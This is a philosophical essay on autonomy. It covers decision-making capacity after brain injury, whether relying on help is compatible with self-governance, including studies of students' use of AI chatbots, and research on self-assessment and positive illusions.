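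Later in the interview, he said he wanted a completely fresh start in a place where nobody knew him. When the interviewer asked whether he would want help, he said he would do it himself, and that he was sick of hospital care. He had just explained how this reasoning had failed him before, but the explanation had no visible effect on his new plan.

Owen and colleagues therefore distinguish between kinds of awareness by when the patient has it and whether the patient uses it. Retrospective awareness comes after the decision, as when the man looked back on his discharge. Concurrent awareness is present at the time of deciding, and it is "online" only if the patient also uses it to decide. Another man had concurrent awareness that wasn't online. He agreed that he now lost his temper easily, but in almost the same breath he threatened to go and punch a noisy patient nearby.

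The two men may have different problems. The first seems to lose sight of his limits whenever he starts planning, which is a failure of self-assessment. The second knows about his temper even as he loses it, so he may lack control rather than knowledge. A third man in the study condemned his own offensive remarks and said he spent two hours a day apologising for them, but couldn't stop. He is more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than like the chef. Owen and colleagues call awareness "online" only when it affects the decision, so they count a lack of control as a lack of online awareness. In *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity after Brain Injury* (2018), Owen, Freyenhagen and Martin later distinguish three abilities that patients need and that such injuries can compromise: online awareness, the ability to step back from impulses, and the ability to sense in advance what matters in a situation.

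The man who wanted a fresh start is the most important of the six for theories of autonomy. He could take in evidence about himself and state it accurately, but his plans didn't reflect it. He would have seemed to understand himself very well to a doctor who asked only about the past. Standard tests might not have revealed the problem either. He was impaired on one test of executive function and "very superior" on another, yet the gap between his own and others' ratings of his behaviour was the largest in the group.

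Interviews with six men can show that this pattern exists, but not how common it is. Owen and colleagues chose patients whose decisions had already worried someone, and they had no comparison group. Many people without brain injuries know that they have a bad temper and shout anyway, so some of what Owen and colleagues found may be ordinary weakness.

### The legal test

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for whether a person may make a particular decision herself. *Traumatic Brain Injury with Personality Change* (Whiting, 2019) explains that she lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to decide. To be able to decide, she must understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate her decision.

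Self-assessment isn't on this list, but it matters when the relevant information includes facts about the person's own impairments. The man who wanted to leave hospital could presumably understand what discharge meant, remember it long enough to discuss it, and say what he wanted. It's doubtful whether he could weigh the information. If he stops taking into account that he couldn't cope at home whenever he considers going there, he can't weigh that fact against his wish to leave.

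The Act also provides that nobody lacks capacity merely for making an unwise decision. Suppose two patients insist on going home against advice. One says he may well fall, and couldn't manage the stairs last time, but would rather take the risk than spend another month on the ward. The other says he is fine. Their decisions are equally unwise, but only the first patient has clearly weighed the danger. Owen and colleagues would treat a series of unwise decisions as a reason to assess someone, and then look for evidence of incapacity in how he decides.

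Assessors don't always distinguish between being unable to weigh a choice and choosing irresponsibly. Whiting discusses a court case about a woman who said she would take a sum of competition money at once, without considering whether to wait for a far larger one. A doctor gave relevant testimony that she couldn't weigh the consequences, but also called her behaviour irresponsible, which was beside the point. She would have been entitled to take the smaller sum if she had thought about the larger one and preferred not to wait.

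*Case and Commentary* (2008) describes a similar disagreement between doctors about a Mr Thompson, who had a traumatic brain injury. He passed the cognitive examination, explained the risks and benefits of his surgery, and no longer wanted his wife to make decisions for him. The junior doctor thought he was impaired because he was now "a different person". The senior doctor replied that a change of personality didn't entitle anyone to override his autonomy. The senior doctor is right about the principle, since someone can acquire new preferences and still weigh information. But Owen and colleagues' interviews suggest that Mr Thompson's good answers aren't enough to show he can decide for himself, because the doctors still need to know whether he uses the information when he makes decisions.

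### Does this license overruling the overconfident?

Suppose that poor self-assessment reduces autonomy, and respect for autonomy is the main reason to let people make their own mistakes. Then anyone who thinks a person overrates herself seems to have less reason to leave her alone. Since many healthy people overrate themselves, other people would end up making a great many decisions for them.

Judgements about capacity concern particular decisions. The chef may be unable to judge whether he can cater for a wedding but still able to decide whether to take antibiotics. Showing that someone misjudges one ability therefore does not give anyone else a general right to run that person's life.

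Capacity in law is also a threshold, and everyone who meets it has the same authority over their own decisions. A person who weighs information clumsily keeps that authority as long as she can do so well enough. So even if overconfidence makes her somewhat less autonomous, it doesn't follow that others may overrule her. But a theory of autonomy can't set the threshold by itself. According to Whiting, lawmakers have to balance respecting people's choices against protecting vulnerable people, and have avoided an ideal standard of rationality because few would meet it.

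Whiting doubts that the law treats similar people alike. A brain-injured man can lose his authority to decide because he is impulsive, but many healthy people are impulsive and keep theirs. Owen and colleagues reply that the healthy person could stop and deliberate but chooses not to, whereas the patient can't. Whiting thinks this claim needs evidence, because many impulsive shoppers seem unable to step back while the impulse lasts. Pointing to the patient's brain injury doesn't help much if the same mechanisms turn out to underlie both people's behaviour. Whiting also asks why the law should favour people who deliberate over those who value spontaneity.

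Overconfidence is easier to handle in one respect, because an assessor can give people evidence about their abilities and see how they respond. The employee whose manager praised every report would revise her opinion after one frank review. The man who wanted a fresh start had learned from a disastrous discharge, yet still planned as if it had never happened. But some healthy people never learn either, like the hiker who blames bad luck every time she falls in a river, and it is hard to argue that she governs herself better than he does. The best reason for leaving her alone may be that officials could easily abuse a power to overrule healthy people who misjudge themselves. That risk does not justify overruling him, and it is a reason for caution in his case too.

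The law requires some of that caution. Before anyone concludes that a person lacks capacity, they must take all practicable steps to help the person decide. Owen and colleagues suggest bringing in an adviser whom the patient trusts and who understands brain injury, or postponing the decision if the patient's awareness is likely to improve. A study of 123 people, reported in the handbook chapter, gives some grounds for waiting, since it found better overall awareness a year after injury than at about 45 days. For the man who wanted to leave hospital, someone could keep his own account of his last discharge in front of him while he plans the next one. If he weighs it and still wants to go, the choice is his. If he can't weigh it, others must decide in his best interests, taking his wishes into account.

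Support can also mean restricting someone less. Yelnik and colleagues point out that forbidding stroke patients to walk alone prevents falls, but that patients can only improve their balance by using it. Their department therefore considers physical ability and behaviour, including signs of anosognosia, and decides whether each patient may walk alone, with someone watching, or with physical help. Staff review this decision at least once a week.

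## Can an agent rely on help and still be autonomous?

When a man with a brain injury plans his discharge from hospital, an adviser who keeps reminding him of his last discharge is helping him to decide for himself. This can be true only if a person can govern himself with someone else's help. Many people instead think of autonomy as managing without anyone, and they have good reasons.

### The case for managing alone

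A hiker who needs a guide to ford rivers may have to accept a high price, a long wait or a lecture. Even if the guide is too decent to take advantage of her, she depends on his decency. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. According to Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives*, Marina Oshana follows Pettit and makes immunity to such interference a condition of autonomy.

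Managing alone also builds skill. A hiker who follows the guide across ten rivers gets little practice in judging the water. She also learns little about her own ability, because ten safe crossings behind an expert don't show whether she could have made any of them alone.

Responsibility is also clearer when she crosses alone, because she knows that nobody else will check the depth. When two people cross together, each may assume that the other has checked. *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) describes a study of children in kindergarten and first grade who often didn't ask for help when they ran into a problem. They thought the adult was responsible for solving it and finishing the task.

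Early researchers on child development assumed that growing up meant relying less on others, and that a child who kept asking for help past early childhood had developed badly. Feminist philosophers have criticised the adult version of this ideal of independence, the "self-made man". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that if being autonomous means rejecting close relationships, people who value them, and women in particular, lose the social and political advantages of being seen as autonomous.

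This criticism doesn't answer the worry about domination. But the guide has power over the hiker mainly because she has no alternative to him. If five guides worked the river, or the law fixed their fees, she would be safer from him without getting any better at fording. Going alone wouldn't end her reliance on other people either, since she would still trust whoever drew her map. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) describes a similar argument by disability scholars, that someone who travels "independently" in a power wheelchair depends on paved roads, electricity and people who do repairs.

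An agent who relies on help can also remain responsible for the result. An editor who relies on a fact-checker, for example, is still responsible for the article. The argument from skill is harder to dismiss, and its strength depends on the kind of help.

### Deciding and carrying out

In 1988, the ethicist Bart Collopy argued that conflicts over autonomy in long-term care can begin with a failure to draw basic distinctions. One of his distinctions, now standard in research on nursing homes, is between decisional autonomy, the ability to make one's own decisions, and executional autonomy, the ability to carry them out. A resident who can't dress herself may lack executional autonomy and still decide to wear the blue dress. The chef with the brain injury has nearly the opposite problem, since he can chop onions but can't judge whether to take on a wedding.

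Carers can easily confuse being unable to act with being unable to decide, for example by picking out a resident's clothes because they have to put them on her anyway. Health Care Ethics USA calls the frail patient who can decide but not act one of the greatest challenges for health care providers. *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes* draws on a definition that allows such a patient to be autonomous, because it defines autonomy as the capacity to affect one's surroundings so as to live the kind of life one wants, whether or not one can carry things out oneself.

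Disabled activists had already turned much the same idea into a political demand. In the independent living movement, which spread through the United States in the 1970s, they used "independence" to mean control over one's own life, including over the assistants one employs. If one woman spends two hours dressing herself and is then too tired to go out, and another has an assistant who dresses her in fifteen minutes, the first does more unaided. The activists would call the second woman more independent, as long as she decides when she gets up and what she wears.

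Jang and colleagues examined 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and found that their authors tended to equate autonomy with doing things unaided. They chose these papers from a set of 605 for their theoretical content, so the sample can't show how common this view is among engineers. They propose replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" A person may act alone or with others, and in either case the terms may be her own or somebody else's. A wheelchair user who has a carer do a task because she finds a device more trouble than it is worth has chosen to rely on someone. A person whose relatives give her a device and stop visiting has been forced to rely on herself.

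Control over decisions is worth less when other people carry them out unreliably. If a resident decides to go for a walk at ten and nobody comes to help until noon, the staff have determined when she walks. Jang and colleagues mention research on people with intellectual disabilities whose arrangements with personal assistants gave them a sense of belonging but left them subject to the assistants' schedules and attitudes. The distinction between deciding and carrying out shows that autonomy doesn't require doing things unaided, but not that all arrangements for help are equally good.

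### Relationships as causes and as parts

Philosophers who reject the ideal of self-sufficiency often call their accounts relational, a term that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar helped to establish with a collection of essays in 2000. On these accounts, relationships may help to cause autonomy, or they may be part of what autonomy is. A swimming teacher helps to cause a child's ability to swim, but the child can later swim without the teacher. Having a spouse, by contrast, is part of what being married is.

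The causal claim is easy to accept. Children learn from parents and teachers to reflect on what they want and to trust their own judgement. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought they learn to supervise themselves in the same way. In Nelson-Le Gall's summary of his view, an adult first plans, monitors and evaluates the child's activity, and the child gradually takes over these roles. If Vygotsky is right, noticing one's own limits also begins as something a child does with an adult.

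Adults may need support to be autonomous, though a defender of independence could argue that people need help only until they become autonomous. *The dependency paradox in close relationships* reports converging evidence that accepting a partner's dependence promotes that partner's independence. Joel Anderson, who also wrote *Knowing Your Own Strength* with Lux, has argued with the philosopher Axel Honneth that autonomy requires self-trust, self-respect and self-esteem. People find it hard to sustain these attitudes if others treat their views as not worth hearing. For example, a hiker whose companions laugh at every opinion she offers about the river may stop forming opinions about it.

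Oshana makes the stronger claim that some relationships are incompatible with autonomy by definition. She understands autonomy as real power over the course of one's life, so a slave lacks it even if he thinks clearly and fully endorses his own values. Others apply a similar condition to single choices, counting a choice as autonomous only if the person has a wide enough range of significant options.

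Andrea Westlund's account is relational in another way. She thinks an autonomous person is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, she says she has never been much tempted by the idea of a "true" self that governs. For her, a motive is one's own in the sense that one takes responsibility for it. Her account of autonomy refers to other people but doesn't require anyone to be present or helpful. A hermit could presumably be ready to answer critics even if none ever came.

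None of these accounts treats accepting help as a threat to autonomy in itself, but they disagree about how bad relationships affect it. On the causal view, a woman who grew up among people who encouraged her to think for herself could remain fully autonomous under a tyrant, at least until his treatment damaged her ability to do so, whereas on Oshana's view she would lose her autonomy as soon as he took power.

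### How people ask

Nelson-Le Gall breaks help-seeking into a series of steps, each of which can go wrong separately. Psychologists once treated it mainly as something a person either does or doesn't do.

People have to notice that they need help before they can ask for it, and this takes self-assessment. In one of Nelson-Le Gall's studies, third- and fifth-grade children gave a tentative answer, could then ask for help, and then gave a definite answer. Both grades got about the same number of tentative answers right, but the fifth-graders asked for help more often when they needed it and ended up with fewer wrong answers. In another study, three-year-olds had the most need of an adult tutor's help with a problem, but they ignored the tutor more than four- and five-year-olds did. Noticing the need also takes some knowledge of the subject. A hiker who has never heard of undercurrents won't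 ask about them, and an expert doesn't have to, so people with a moderate amount of knowledge may ask the most.

The person then has to decide whether to ask. Even 20-month-olds who can't remember where a toy is will sometimes turn to a parent, but older people have more to lose. In a 1972 experiment, Tessler and Schwartz had college students listen to recorded conversations and pick out neurotic behaviour. The students could consult guidelines, but the experimenters told them that success depended on their own mental health and intelligence, so using the guidelines meant admitting a weakness. Students with high self-esteem consulted them later and less often than those with low self-esteem. High self-esteem can therefore discourage people from asking for help even when it is readily available.

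The hiker then has to decide what kind of help she wants and whom to ask. She might want to know where the riverbed is firm, or she might want somebody to carry her pack across. She needs a helper who is competent and willing. As children get older, they mention competence less often when they explain their choice of helper, apparently because they take it for granted, and think more about whether the person will agree. The hiker also has to word her request so that it gets the help she wants. If she asks "What do you think of the river?", the helper may only comment on the scenery.

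Finally, she has to judge the answer. If the guide says "left of the big rock" and she can see two big rocks, she has to ask again or find someone who gives clearer directions. A person who takes all these steps has done a good deal of planning and monitoring, and it would be strange to call her passive because somebody else supplied the answer.

### A hint or the answer

Nelson-Le Gall distinguishes instrumental help-seeking, in which a learner wants just enough help to solve the problem herself, such as a hint or an explanation, from executive help-seeking, in which she wants someone else to solve it. Komissarouk and Nadler (2014), in *"I" Seek Autonomy, "We" Rely on Each Other*, make a similar distinction between autonomy-oriented requests, where people ask to learn how to fix a problem, and dependency-oriented requests, where they ask the helper to fix it. Their three studies link the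 choice to whether people think of themselves as separate individuals or as members of a group. In *Adolescents' approaches to seeking help from informal helpers*, 299 high-school students reported how they sought help with personal problems from their mothers and close friends, and they preferred autonomous help-seeking.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens when people lose AI help. In their first experiment, online volunteers worked on 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had an AI chatbot for the first 12. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a volunteer could just type "answer?". The experimenters then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the chatbot group solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone from the start. The chatbot group also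 skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

This difference is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak volunteers could pass that test by copying from the chatbot. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the group without the chatbot and 6 of the 191 in the group with it. In a second experiment, they screened volunteers with three easy problems before anyone had help. The remaining 585 people scored 71% in the chatbot group and 77% in the group without it. The chatbot group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

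The volunteers in the second experiment also reported how they had used the chatbot:

| Group | People | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end | Change in share solved since the first three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 277 | 77% | 7% | up 1 point |
| Used it mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | down 11 points |
| Used it for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | up 5 points |
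| Had it but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | up 11 points |

These numbers fit Nelson-Le Gall's distinction well, but the volunteers chose how to use the chatbot. People who ignored it (last row) did much better than people who never had one, despite having no more help, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups didn't differ significantly on the first three problems, but those problems were too few and too easy to reveal much about earlier differences.

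Asking for a hint is also a skill, and many students lack it. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded the questions that 44 undergraduates asked a chatbot while programming. Fewer than a quarter of the questions specified both what the student needed to know and what form of help she wanted, which left the chatbot to determine how much help to give. The students often overestimated how specific they had been. In a second study, 40 students received training in asking questions, and half of them also used a tool that prompted them to revise vague ones. Those with the tool asked more specific questions, even in their first drafts, and remembered more a week later. They may have remembered more because they asked better questions, but the tool also showed them lists of relevant concepts, which may have taught them something directly.

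"Autonomy-oriented" is a slightly misleading name for requests of this sort, because they aim at future independence, which a person may or may not want. A woman who asks her assistant to button her shirt every morning makes a dependency-oriented request, and she may still be governing her own life well. Nelson-Le Gall accepts that some problems call for executive help, but worries about people who keep getting more help than they need.

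### The wife who always defers

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. Nobody forces her, and she is proud to serve him. She seems to pass Frankfurt's test, since she wholeheartedly endorses her wish to defer. Yet many philosophers think she is not fully autonomous.

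Garnett agrees with them but doesn't think the wife's deference has to be foreign to her real self. It may go as deep as anything in her. He suggests that ruling oneself also means not being ruled by somebody else. The wife treats her husband's wishes as weighty reasons to act, whatever they are. Although he makes no threats, she relates to his will as a robber's victim relates to the robber's. The victim would hand over her ring or stand on one leg if the robber demanded that instead of her purse.

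A patient who follows his doctor's orders may look equally servile. Garnett answers that the patient is relying on the doctor's judgement, not her wishes. If she told him that one medicine was best for him but that she would very much like him to take another, a patient who respected her expertise would take the first. If he took the second only because she wanted him to, he would be deferring to her will. The same test applies to the hiker. If the guide says the ford is dangerous, she has a reason to wait. But if he says she could cross safely but he would rather she didn't, and she waits only because he wants her to, she has begun to obey him.

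Deferring to someone's judgement can also go too far, as Garnett acknowledges. A hiker who asks the guide whether she is hungry isn't obeying him, but she is leaving him to answer a question that she can answer better. She asks too much because she underrates her own competence. Like someone who asks too little because he overrates himself, she isn't guided by what she can actually do.

Westlund allows that a woman could autonomously commit herself to norms that subordinate her if she is prepared to answer for this commitment. When a friend asks why she is moving, she might show this by defending an ideal of marriage and taking the friend's objections seriously, rather than only repeating that her husband wants to go. A critic could reply that a good defence makes her responsible for her choice without giving her any more control over her life. Garnett can accept both points because he holds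 that someone can autonomously choose a life with less autonomy.

### Nobody to ask

Suppose no guide works on the hiker's river. She knows she can't ford it alone, so she turns back. Nothing is wrong with her judgement or self-control, and on most theories based only on a person's psychology, she is as autonomous as ever. On theories that require an adequate range of options, she may be less autonomous, though one blocked route on a walking holiday would hardly make her options inadequate.

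Joseph Raz, whose work Stoljar discusses, gives a more serious case. A woman shares an island with a dangerous beast and spends all her time and thought protecting herself from it. She has some options, and not only trivial ones, but Raz denies that she leads an autonomous life. A disabled person without an assistant may be in a milder version of this position if getting washed, dressed and fed takes up her whole day. She makes all her own decisions but has almost no time for anything beyond basic care, so she seems to govern each action while having little control over her life as a whole.

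Having nobody to ask also affects self-assessment in the long run. People without anyone to give them honest feedback can keep the ability to learn about themselves but have very little to learn from, like the employee whose manager praised every report.

### The helper who lies

In another of Garnett's examples, a doctor recommends a medicine to a patient. While she is away from her computer, he sees an open email and learns that she has a grudge against him and recommended the medicine because it will harm him. He can still rely on her expertise by taking the medicine she privately thinks best.

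Most patients never see the email. One who takes the harmful medicine has been as careful as anyone could expect, and he believed he was following the doctor's judgement. The doctor has still directed what he does, much as the rival directed the hiker by altering her map. The best argument for independence is that relying on a helper gives that person a way to steer you. But the hiker was walking alone, so avoiding helpers offers only limited protection. Getting a second opinion offers more, because a lying doctor then has to fool both the patient and the other doctor.

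Manipulation can also change a person's motives instead of her information. Philosophers imagine a hypnotist who gives someone both a desire and the higher-order attitudes that endorse it. She would pass Frankfurt's test, although the hypnotist arranged this. A helper could do something similar more slowly by persuading a capable person that she is helpless. She would then ask for help willingly, based on an estimate of her own abilities, but the helper would have planted that estimate to keep her asking.

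### The learner whose skill fades

A person can let a skill fade without losing autonomy. Someone who uses a calculator may forget how to do long division and still run her own finances. She loses some independence, which matters if the battery dies. But if she also loses her sense of roughly how large the answer should be, she can no longer notice when she has pressed the wrong key. She has to accept whatever number appears, so her control over her finances depends on luck.

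Protection therefore matters most for learners who hand over the skills they use to judge help. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), an essay on AI in education, warns that chatbots can feel empowering while they make learners dependent. It adopts the view that agency requires both having choices and being able to make good decisions and act on them. On this view, a student who freely chooses to copy every answer may be losing the ability to choose well later.

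Liu and colleagues' experiments give limited support to this worry. A session of about fifteen minutes is too short for much skill to decay, and their chatbot users may just have missed the practice that the others got. Persistence is more closely connected to self-government than skill with fractions is, since a person who gives up easily will struggle to carry out any plan. But the fraction problems give weaker evidence about persistence than about skill. Two experiments used them, and only the one with the faulty screening found a clear overall difference in how often people skipped problems. In the other, people who had mainly asked for answers skipped more than those without a chatbot. Liu and colleagues report that people who lost the chatbot also gave up more often in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

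### When asking is self-direction

A person who asks for help directs herself when the request serves her own aim and responds to her own estimate of what she lacks. The deferential wife fails the first condition if she has no aims except her husband's, and the hiker who asks whether she is hungry fails the second. The person must also be able to question or reject the answer, though she doesn't have to question it every time. A hiker who has checked that the guide is reliable can follow him across without asking about each stone.

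A traveler will find it harder to check her guide if he knows far more about rivers than she does. She can't assess his reading of the current, but she can find out whether his other clients got across, ask a second guide, or see whether he ever admits to being unsure. She can also keep an alternative, such as a bridge downstream or money for another guide, so that she can still turn him down. A disabled person who can dismiss an assistant has this kind of control over help she needs every day.

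People who can't reliably notice when they need help can sometimes arrange it in advance. The brain-injured man who forgets his shopping list knows that his memory is terrible whenever his therapist asks about it. During one of these conversations, he could ask his sister to phone him every Saturday before he leaves for the shop. He won't think of the list on Saturday morning, so he will rely on her to remind him. But he chose this arrangement for a good reason that he understood at the time, and he can tell her to stop.

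## Can an agent gain by overestimating itself?

Knowing a discouraging fact about oneself can be useful. A man who knows he tends to forget his shopping list, for example, can have his sister phone him every Saturday to remind him. But other people seem to do better by not dwelling on such facts. Suppose a novelist overestimates her talent. She writes two books that nobody wants and a third that finds a publisher. An equally talented friend, who judges her own talent more accurately, gives up after her first book. The friend's accuracy does not seem to make her more of an agent than the novelist, or more in charge of her life.

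If cases like this are common, they count against any view that agency requires accuracy, and against Anderson and Lux's view that autonomy requires it.

### How well people know their abilities

Most people would do badly on a strict test of accuracy. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, by the psychologists David Dunning, Chip Heath and Jerry Suls, covers people's forecasts as well as their ratings of their own skill. *Picture Imperfect*, a popular account of the same research in Scientific American, reports that students finished their theses three weeks later than their most realistic estimate and one week later than their worst-case estimate. It also reports that when doctors were 88% confident that a patient had pneumonia, they were right only 20% of the time.

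Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies, to measure how closely people's ratings of their abilities match their performance. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, then of two people who rate themselves differently, the one with the higher rating performs better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

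The correlation was highest for language competence (0.63) and lowest for nonverbal skills (0.09), such as telling from someone's face whether he is lying. Zell and Krizan think feedback explains much of this difference. A language learner finds out quickly when a waiter doesn't understand her, but someone who trusts a liar may never find out. People also judged specific abilities better than broad ones (0.28 against 0.18). Surprisingly, they rated themselves almost as accurately before the test (0.27) as after it (0.29). Zell and Krizan suggest that people who think badly of themselves find the same test harder, so taking it confirms what they already believed.

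A correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low, since it would stay the same if everyone added ten points to their own rating. Other studies suggest that people usually overrate themselves. In a survey of nearly a million American high school seniors in the 1970s, 70% claimed above-average leadership skills and only 2% put themselves below average. But people tend to rank themselves below average at juggling, because they think about how often they drop the balls and forget that nearly everyone else drops them too.

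A person can judge her own ability correctly and still misjudge how she ranks against others. A hiker at a river needs to know whether she can get across, and other hikers' strength doesn't matter. Rank matters more to a violinist applying for one of ten places at a music school. Many of the best-known findings about overconfidence concern rank, so they are weaker evidence about decisions like the hiker's than they seem.

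### The least skilled

People who are bad at a task would benefit most from judging their own ability accurately, but Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that they are the least able to do so. Recognising that a sentence is ungrammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one, so someone without this knowledge makes more mistakes and also misses them. In four studies, Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

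Critics think much of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone in a class guesses that she got 14 questions out of 20 right, whatever her actual score. Students who got 10 have overrated themselves by 4, and students who got 17 have underrated themselves by 3. The weakest students look the most overconfident, although nobody in the class has more insight into her own score than anyone else. The example roughly matches one of Kruger and Dunning's logic tests, in which the bottom quarter averaged 10, the top quarter averaged 17, and both guessed about 14, according to another Scientific American article.

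Self-ratings usually rise somewhat with ability. But as long as the correlation is well below 1, people with very low or very high scores will on average rate themselves closer to the middle than they belong, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Most people also rate themselves above average. Together, these two effects make low scorers' estimates far too high and high scorers' estimates only a little too low.

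Kruger and Dunning anticipated the point about regression and replied that low scorers misjudged themselves by much more than high scorers did, but a general tendency to rate oneself above average would explain that. Their better reply was an experiment in which 140 students did ten logic problems. Each problem showed four cards and a rule, and students had to say which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 problems on average and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then had about ten minutes of training on such problems while the rest did something unrelated, and all of them reviewed their own answers. Low scorers who had the training lowered their estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

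Regression can't explain why the training lowered the estimates. But the training taught students how to find the right answers, so it helped them in much the same way as an answer sheet would have. The experiment is good evidence that people who don't know the logic can't spot their own logical errors. It is less clear that this holds for other skills, because people can notice some failures without having the skill, as when someone who can't swim notices that she is sinking.

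In the same experiment, untrained low scorers correctly identified only 3.5 of their ten answers as right or wrong. They had almost no right answers, so this figure doesn't show that they were very bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who gets nearly everything wrong and thinks she got most of it right will score about this badly.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for the effect without dividing people into quarters. If less able people are worse at judging themselves, their errors should be more widely scattered than other people's. Gignac and Zajenkowski asked 929 people to estimate their own intelligence, gave them a reasoning test, and found no significant difference in scatter. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they converted the self-ratings to a common scale.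 According to *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, a new analysis using Hiller's conversion found no evidence for the effect either. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, calls its influence negligible and confined to a limited part of the population.

These later studies concern intelligence, which people rarely get to check against a score, so they don't settle what happens with grammar or flying. But they make it doubtful that unskilled people are especially blind to their own lack of skill. The unskilled may just make the same flattering estimate as everyone else and fall further short of it. Which explanation is right may not matter much in practice. *Do you know yourself?* (Young, 2020) describes a study in which student pilots who did badly on a knowledge test grossly overestimated their ability, which would endanger their passengers in either case.

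### Would most people fail the requirement?

If autonomy required accurate beliefs about all of one's abilities, few people would be fully autonomous. But the studies probably make people look worse at judging themselves than they are in daily life, because psychologists can only calculate a correlation between self-ratings and performance for tasks at which people differ. If everyone in a study could climb a flight of stairs and said so, everyone would be right but there would be no correlation to report, so nobody runs such a study. People also know that they can make tea and can't lift a car, and most of what they do in a day depends on judgements like these.

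The requirement applies to particular tasks and comes in degrees, so it implies that someone may govern herself less well as a manager than as a tennis player, because managers get slower and vaguer feedback. The correlation between self-rated and actual managerial competence is only 0.04, according to Scientific American. It does not seem absurd that a manager who has no idea whether she is good at her job has less control over what happens to her department.

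Requiring agents to respond to evidence is more plausible than requiring them to be right, but it faces a harder problem. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (Bortolotti, 2018) reports that people accept good news about their future and tend to dismiss bad news. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes research suggesting that even hard facts do little or nothing to reduce overconfidence. If ordinary people don't respond to evidence about themselves, they fail this requirement too.

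People may be able to respond to evidence about their own limits, but they often don't. In a study that Scientific American describes, students expected to finish an assignment about four days before the deadline. Asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before, and that was when they finished this one. A team revising a school curriculum made the same mistake. Its most pessimistic member predicted that the job would take about two and a half years, but it took eight. After the predictions, one member had admitted, when asked, that in his experience such teams took at least seven years, if they finished at all.

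These people resemble the brain-injured man who could explain why his discharge from hospital had gone wrong and then planned the next one in the same way. They had the evidence and could state it when asked, but they hadn't used it in their planning. Bortolotti reports that healthy people become less biased when they have more information about a judgement and feel more accountable for it. So the difference between them and the patient may be how much prompting they need. A defender of the requirement can accept this and say that most people are less self-governing than they could be.

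Russell (2017), in *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics*, would object to the very aim of self-knowledge. She thinks philosophers have wrongly treated lucid, reflective decision-making as the model of human agency. She argues that people never fully understand themselves, and that insisting on doing so can make them worse company. She discusses the husband in Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, whose confidence that he knows who he is goes with a lack of compassion and humour. But Russell is mostly concerned with motives and values. A person might become kinder by accepting that she doesn't know why she married, but it is harder to see what she would gain by accepting similar uncertainty about her abilities, such as whether she can swim.

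### Positive illusions

In 1988, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown challenged the assumption that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately. They argued that healthy people tend to think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events, and be unrealistically optimistic about the future. Taylor called these tendencies positive illusions and described them as small distortions that make things look better than they are.

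Albert Bandura's work on self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do what a goal requires, gives one reason to think that overestimating oneself can help. Bandura held that people with more of this belief put in more effort and keep going for longer when they meet obstacles. The Human Flourishing Lab's *The Psychological Building Blocks of Agency* (2025) lists three components of agency: belief in one's ability to complete a goal, optimism and imagination. On this definition, agency requires a favourable estimate of oneself, whether or not it is accurate.

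Bortolotti accepts that positive illusions can help people achieve their goals but doesn't think the illusions have to be small. Her main examples come from research on illness by Taylor and others. Men with HIV were more optimistic about not developing AIDS than men without HIV. The more optimistic men made more effort to look after their health. Women with breast cancer often believed they could keep it from coming back, and some insisted they had been cured although their records showed that the disease was progressing. Although these beliefs were not small distortions, they went with signs of good mental health.

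Bortolotti judges a belief by whether it helps a person see herself as competent and her goal as worth pursuing and within reach. A woman who thinks she can control whether her cancer returns has a reason to exercise, while a smoker who thinks he will never get lung cancer has no reason to stop smoking, though both may be equally wrong about the risk. Bortolotti warns against beliefs that make people feel invulnerable, because they stop people from preparing for trouble.

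The distinction is useful, but the evidence that illusions cause the benefits is weak. Someone who has started eating well and exercising has some reason to feel more hopeful, so the habits may have produced the optimism. Zell and Krizan make a similar point about Taylor and Brown's claim. People with slightly inflated views of themselves tend to be happier and have more friends, but nobody has established which causes which.

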